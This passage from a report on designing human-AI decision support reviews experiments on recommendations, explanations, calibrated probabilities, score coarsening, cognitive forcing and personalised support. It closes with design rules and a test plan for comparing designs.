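| House prices (Le and colleagues) | Option analysis; recommendation with evidence | 50% | Not measured | Lay people | Option analysis cut agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points |
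| Incomes (Kornowicz) | Option analysis; recommendation | About 75% | Measured by Brier score | Lay people | No significant difference |
| Sepsis (Sivaraman and colleagues) | Several options; one recommendation | 31.8% | 47.1% | Critical care physicians | 47.9% and 56.3%, not significant |
| Moles (Xu and colleagues) | Prediction; prediction with written explanation | 83.3% | 69.7% | Lay people | Explanation increased both gains and losses |
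| Skin diseases (Xu and colleagues) | Prediction; prediction with written explanation | About 79% | 11.5% | Primary care physicians | Prediction alone 8 points ahead, not significant |
| Scans (Spitzer and colleagues) | Short answer; step-by-step reasoning | 75% and 80% | About 78% on selected cases | Radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning 7 points ahead |
| Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Recommendation; highlighted route | 80% | 83.5% in pilot tests | Lay people | Route reduced overreliance on hard mazes |
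| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | Written explanation; probabilities | 60% | 24.6% | Students | 57.0% and 60.5%, not significant |
| Law-school questions (Cohen and colleagues) | Answer alone; AI-written explanation | 60% | Not measured | Students | 48.5% and 72.5% |
| Questions with a tempting answer (Shaw and Nave) | Chatbot answer with short rationale | About 50% | 45.8% | Lay people | 71.0% when the AI was right, 31.5% when wrong |
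| Film details (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Chatbot answer | Near 0% | 27.5% | Lay people | 9.2% |
| Any | Quoted evidence; a language model's verdict | Any | Any | Specialists | Untested |
| Any | Arguments for every option; recommendation | Any | Any | Specialists | Untested |
| The same cases for both groups | Recommendation; recommendation with explanation | Any | Any | Generalists and specialists | Untested |
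| Any | Evidence with a key document missing; wrong verdict | Not applicable | Any | Any | Untested |

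## Design guidance: choosing and presenting the role

In the experiments, no role was best in every setting, and several of the combinations that designers face are untested. The results still support some working rules, as long as designers know which were tested directly and which are inferred. Before choosing a role, a designer should find out whether people will improve on the AI's answer at all.

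### Automating confident cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to make that decision from data. The AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. The researchers show people this probability and record how often they then judge correctly, which gives a function *V*(*x*). An AI deciding alone is right with probability *x* or 1 – *x*, whichever is larger, so it should decide a case by itself if

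max(*x*, 1 – *x*) > *V*(*x*)

In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements written from Wikipedia articles. They could search the internet, and they earned 35 cents for each correct judgment. GPT-4o, which had no internet access, supplied the probability that each statement was true. The researchers first *calibrated* its raw scores by grouping statements with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

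| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's accuracy | Estimated accuracy of people who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were less accurate than the AI when it was confident and more accurate when it was unsure. They were equally accurate when the AI's probability was about 33% or 69%, so the rule leaves the cases between those values to people and automates the rest. The second stage compared this policy with several others, using about 2,000 new participants.

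| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the probability | 72.3% |
| People, with the probability reduced to three levels | 72.5% |
| AI, on every case | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest without the probability | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest with the probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI added 1.6 points to the accuracy of the AI alone (p < .001). Showing people the probability on their share of the cases added almost nothing (p = .44). *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) reports Alex Moehring's account of the X-ray experiment, in which an uncertain AI assessment made radiologists less accurate than no assessment. A designer can therefore leave an uncertain prediction off the screen with little risk to accuracy if it is only a number, but quotations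 can help people on cases where the AI is unsure.

When a person has to decide every case, the AI's probability is worth showing, since it raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Dividing the cases between people and the AI works only if people are more accurate than the AI where it is unsure. In the follow-up to the DeepMind study they were not, and dividing the cases gained only four items out of 952.

Agarwal and colleagues also used *V*(*x*) to predict results with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. People who saw its probability on every case would score 83.0%, and the best division of cases between people and the model would beat the model alone by less than half a percentage point. That division would still send 13.9% of cases to people, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o.

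These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older model's. The researchers also examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers. A gain of less than half a point is therefore too small to justify the cost of human reviewers.

### Rules for the cases people decide

| Situation | What to show | Supporting result | Tested or inferred |
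|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy on these cases is well above the crossover accuracy | Recommendation | News sorters did best with a recommendation when the AI was right 90% of the time | Tested |
| The person has seconds to act | Recommendation | Target recognition freed operators' attention in the reconnaissance simulation | Inferred, since no group had evidence alone |
| The AI is often wrong on these cases, and the person can judge the evidence | Evidence without an answer | Fact-checkers' recovery rate was 64% with quotations and about 45% with a verdict and reasons | Tested with crowd workers, inferred for specialists |
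| An explanation makes errors easy to see | Recommendation with explanation | A highlighted route reduced overreliance on hard mazes | Tested with mazes, inferred elsewhere |
| The person cannot check the explanation, and following a wrong answer would be very costly | Recommendation without explanation | Written explanations made the AI's errors about moles more damaging | Harm tested, rule inferred |
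| Two answers are nearly tied | Evidence for each answer | People judging house prices noticed when the evidence was close | Inferred from written comments |
| Several related decisions follow without help | A warning that the case needs care | Chess players made fewer mistakes on later moves after a warning than after seeing the best move | Tested in chess, inferred elsewhere |

In these rules, the AI's accuracy means its accuracy on the kind of case in question. An assistant that is right 88% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on low-confidence cases, so the same product may need to recommend on some cases and show evidence on others. Switching between the two requires a confidence score that someone has checked against real outcomes, which rules out probabilities like ChatGPT-5's on the law-school questions.

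### Reducing a score to yes or no

Lenders are legally liable for mortgage decisions, so they often keep people in charge of making them. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested a way to improve such decisions without automating them. *Coarsening* means replacing a detailed score with a few categories, here "above" or "below" a threshold.

A hypothetical loan application illustrates why showing less information might help. The AI gives the applicant a 55% chance of repaying, but the loan officer has a poor impression of the application. The officer refuses the loan because 55% barely favours approval. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the officer knows that applicants in this group usually repay, perhaps 80% of them, and approves. The officer then follows the AI in a case where their own impression would have led to the wrong decision.

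This method makes an applicant at 55% look the same as one at 95%, so an officer with important information that the AI lacks may give that information too little weight in a borderline case. The method suits tasks in which the AI has all the information the decision-maker has.

The experiment met that condition. The 149 loan specialists had an average of 12 years' experience. Each made 50 decisions on simplified versions of real applications, ten with each form of support, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The AI had all the information shown to the specialists, plus additional information.

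| What specialists saw besides the application | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 68% |
| The AI's full score | about 70% |
| Above or below 30% | about 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | about 67% |

Specialists did 4.0 points better with the 50% threshold than with the full score, or 2.9 points after adjustment for differences between the applications, and decided about 7% faster. The other thresholds did not help. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving at 50%, so the successful version was in effect a plain recommendation. The AI alone would have scored 82%, eight points higher than specialists with even the best display.

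In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers did about as well with a three-level signal as with the full probability. They could look up facts that GPT-4o lacked, which may explain the difference from the loan result, but they also saw three categories instead of two. For now, the loan result supports a yes-or-no signal only when the person adds no information.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the benefit of exaggerating a score that people underuse may wear off once people learn that the scores are no longer calibrated. Coarsening the score avoids this problem because a statement such as "above 50%" is still true.

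### Why optional explanations are a weak safeguard

Many products put the explanation behind a button, on the assumption that people will open it when it matters. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this assumption with real $10,000 loans. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), the study's 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's default risk below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI or approve both loans.

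*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar that depended on repayment. According to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, the repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

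The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted race or gender against a borrower, and people who learned this were more likely to override the AI. When the explanation contained arbitrary details instead, the difference between the bonus groups almost vanished. People whose bonus depended on repayment seem to have avoided learning something that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable.

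In a second experiment, participants neglected the explanation even without a moral conflict. They said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused a borrower's "high risk" label. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because a label caused by the gap would now be suspect. But the price they offered fell by 25.6%, and it rose (by 23.7%) only after someone had guided them through the reasoning.

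Loan officers with a conflict of interest are not the only people who neglect optional material. In Kornowicz's income experiment, more than a third of the people with optional evidence failed to open it in at least one of four rounds. Designers should therefore put essential evidence on the main screen. Tests have shown that people skip optional material, but it is an inference that displaying it improves their decisions, and a persuasive explanation that everyone has to read could increase overreliance. Chan also recommends, according to Infobae, that firms train employees to review explanations and document what they find, and reward them for doing so.

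### Asking for the person's answer first

To measure reliance, many researchers record a person's own answer before showing the AI's. A product can do the same to stop people from adopting the AI's view before they have formed their own.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known evidence for *cognitive forcing*, the family of techniques that includes this one. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did, but people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. It mainly benefited people with a high *need for cognition*, who enjoy effortful thinking. The techniques also included showing advice only on request, so the result does not isolate the effect of asking first.

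More direct comparisons found little effect. In the skin experiments, the final accuracy of lay people and physicians differed by two points or less depending on whether they answered before seeing the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong found no systematic effect of showing the AI's signal first or of asking for an estimate beforehand. But they used each alternative order on only about 10% of cases, so they could have missed a small effect.

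The recorded answers could also help if software combined them with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a statistical rule using both people's and the AI's probability estimates would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. Their participants had already seen the AI's probability, so independent first answers might add more.

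Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's seems worthwhile in rare, high-stakes cases and during a trial period, when the first answers show how people would have done alone. This rule is an inference. On a long queue of routine cases, the extra step adds time to every case and has no well-established benefit.

### Changing the support by person and case

If different people benefit from different support, software could learn what to show each of them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system at Harvard and described it in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants read about fictitious patients and chose the most suitable exercise for each, according to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school.

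The system could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help. It chose among these based on the person's need for cognition, their knowledge of the relevant concept and the AI's uncertainty.

To train it, the researchers had 142 people do the task with randomly chosen support. They then applied *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action *a* in each situation *s*. In a simplified form,

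*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [reward now + the best *Q* available in the next situation]

The software picks the action with the highest value. If the goal is accuracy, it receives a reward after each decision, but if the goal is users' learning, the reward comes from test questions at the end, so the software has much less feedback to learn from. Training from existing records, called *offline* learning, avoids trying out bad forms of support on real users.

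In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than the other forms of support, including a fixed recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, people using it did better than either people or the AI alone, which few of the designs in earlier sections achieved. The version trained for learning was less successful, teaching people more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment and only among those with a low need for cognition.

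The trained system also showed that people with a low need for cognition rarely ask for help when it is optional. This is another reason not to make users click a button to see essential support.

The gain in accuracy was found in a test of one task with online participants. Another organisation would have to collect its own records and would need to know the correct answers. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes Modiste, a tool that starts with no data about its users and learns from their decisions as they work. It therefore needs no earlier data on each person, but it has to experiment on them.

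### Reasoning cues for complex expert decisions

A doctor treating sepsis has to weigh the patient's other illnesses and revise the plan as the patient changes, so a single recommendation to accept or reject may not fit the work. Sivaraman and colleagues propose treating a display as a collection of *reasoning cues*, separate pieces of AI information that can each influence the decision. A designer can then ask how each piece contributes to the doctor's thinking.

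In one prototype, the doctor selects a treatment plan. The display shows the patient's predicted risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan and how often doctors chose the plan for similar patients. Selecting another plan changes both figures. Other cues highlight unusual features of the case or recommend a plan.

The researchers also observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams. They give three pieces of advice:

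- Concentrate on decisions where practice varies and doctors have discretion, because alerts about obvious cases often tell experts what they already know.
- Let the cues change as the doctor's needs change.
- On complex cases, provide well-founded information that the doctor doesn't already have.

This advice comes from what clinicians said and did, and the researchers did not measure whether it improves treatment. In the larger sepsis experiment, lists of options did no better than a single recommendation. The framework is therefore most useful for deciding what to prototype, and designers still need to test each cue against the same display without it.

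### A general assistant that chooses how to answer

Some requests to a general assistant need several roles at once. Suppose an office manager asks, "Should we renew our cleaning contract?" and attaches the contract and a year of emails. The contract ends on 31 December and requires 90 days' notice.

The assistant should state the notice deadline, 2 October, outright and quote the clause, because the manager can check the date in seconds and missing it would be expensive. It is less certain whether the service has got worse, so the assistant can report four complaints in the first half of the year and eleven in the second, with links to the emails. It should add that it has not seen complaints made by phone, since the manager cannot notice a gap in evidence that the assistant has selected.

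The decision to renew depends on how much the manager values continuity, price and quality. The assistant could set out the case for renewing and the case for changing supplier, and ask which of the three matters most to her. If she just asks for a recommendation, it should give one and name the assumption that would be most likely to change it if wrong.

All of this is inference, because no experiment has tested an assistant that divides an open-ended request in this way. The Harvard system chose among four fixed forms of support on one task.

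#### The objection that withholding an answer is paternalistic

Adults who ask a question can reasonably expect an answer. Software that withholds one for their own good treats them like pupils and can make their decisions worse. The fact-checkers without AI scored 68.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 86.4% on the same kind of statement, so people working alone would score about 17 points lower. Giving them good evidence would close part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

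The objection holds for many everyday requests, where the AI is better than the user at the task and the user only wants the result. It is weaker when the user has asked to learn, or when an organisation employs someone as an independent check, because a reviewer who starts from the AI's verdict may no longer be independent.

A fair compromise is to show evidence first where there is reason to, say that an answer is available, and give it on request. This respects the user's choice but doesn't guarantee that the user will choose well. The chess-club members who could ask for the answer did so more and more often. Where independent judgment is part of the job, the employer should set the rule openly instead of leaving it to the software.

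### A test plan

An organisation can compare designs on its own cases before choosing one. For example, to choose between a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, and evidence alone, it should randomly assign people to one of these designs or to an *unaided group*. All four groups should work in the same weeks and have the same amount of practice. The organisation should also record the *AI-alone score* on the same cases, to show whether people improve on it.

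The cases should include *seeded errors*, mistakes that testers select or plant on purpose. These should include wrong verdicts, right verdicts with wrong reasons, and sets of evidence with a key document missing. Testers should use past cases with known answers, so that no planted error affects a real decision. People should see a run of correct outputs before the first error, as they would with a good system in ordinary use.

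The number of errors matters more than the total number of cases. For a difference of *d* between two recovery rates near *r*, a common approximation for the number of decisions each group needs is

*n* = 16 × *r* × (1 – *r*) / *d*²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. With *r* at 50% and *d* at 10 points, each group needs 400 decisions on cases the AI got wrong. If each person sees five errors among 25 cases, that takes 80 people per group, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The visual-puzzle experiment had only 80 such decisions per group.

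A test in which the AI is wrong on one case in five may have far more errors than real use, so testers should weight the results for right and wrong outputs by the AI's real error rate. The weighted results may still be off, because people may check less carefully when errors are rarer.

Testers should count results on hard cases separately, and choose those cases by how often people get them wrong without help. If they choose only cases where the AI has low confidence, they will miss cases where it is confident but wrong. The software should also record whether people open optional evidence and how long they take to decide, including on later decisions they make without help.

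Testers should set any threshold for automation on one set of cases and confirm it on another with new people, as Agarwal and colleagues did. When the model changes, they should score the new one working alone and recheck the threshold. If the new model also changes what people see or how often they encounter errors, the organisation should repeat the comparison with people.
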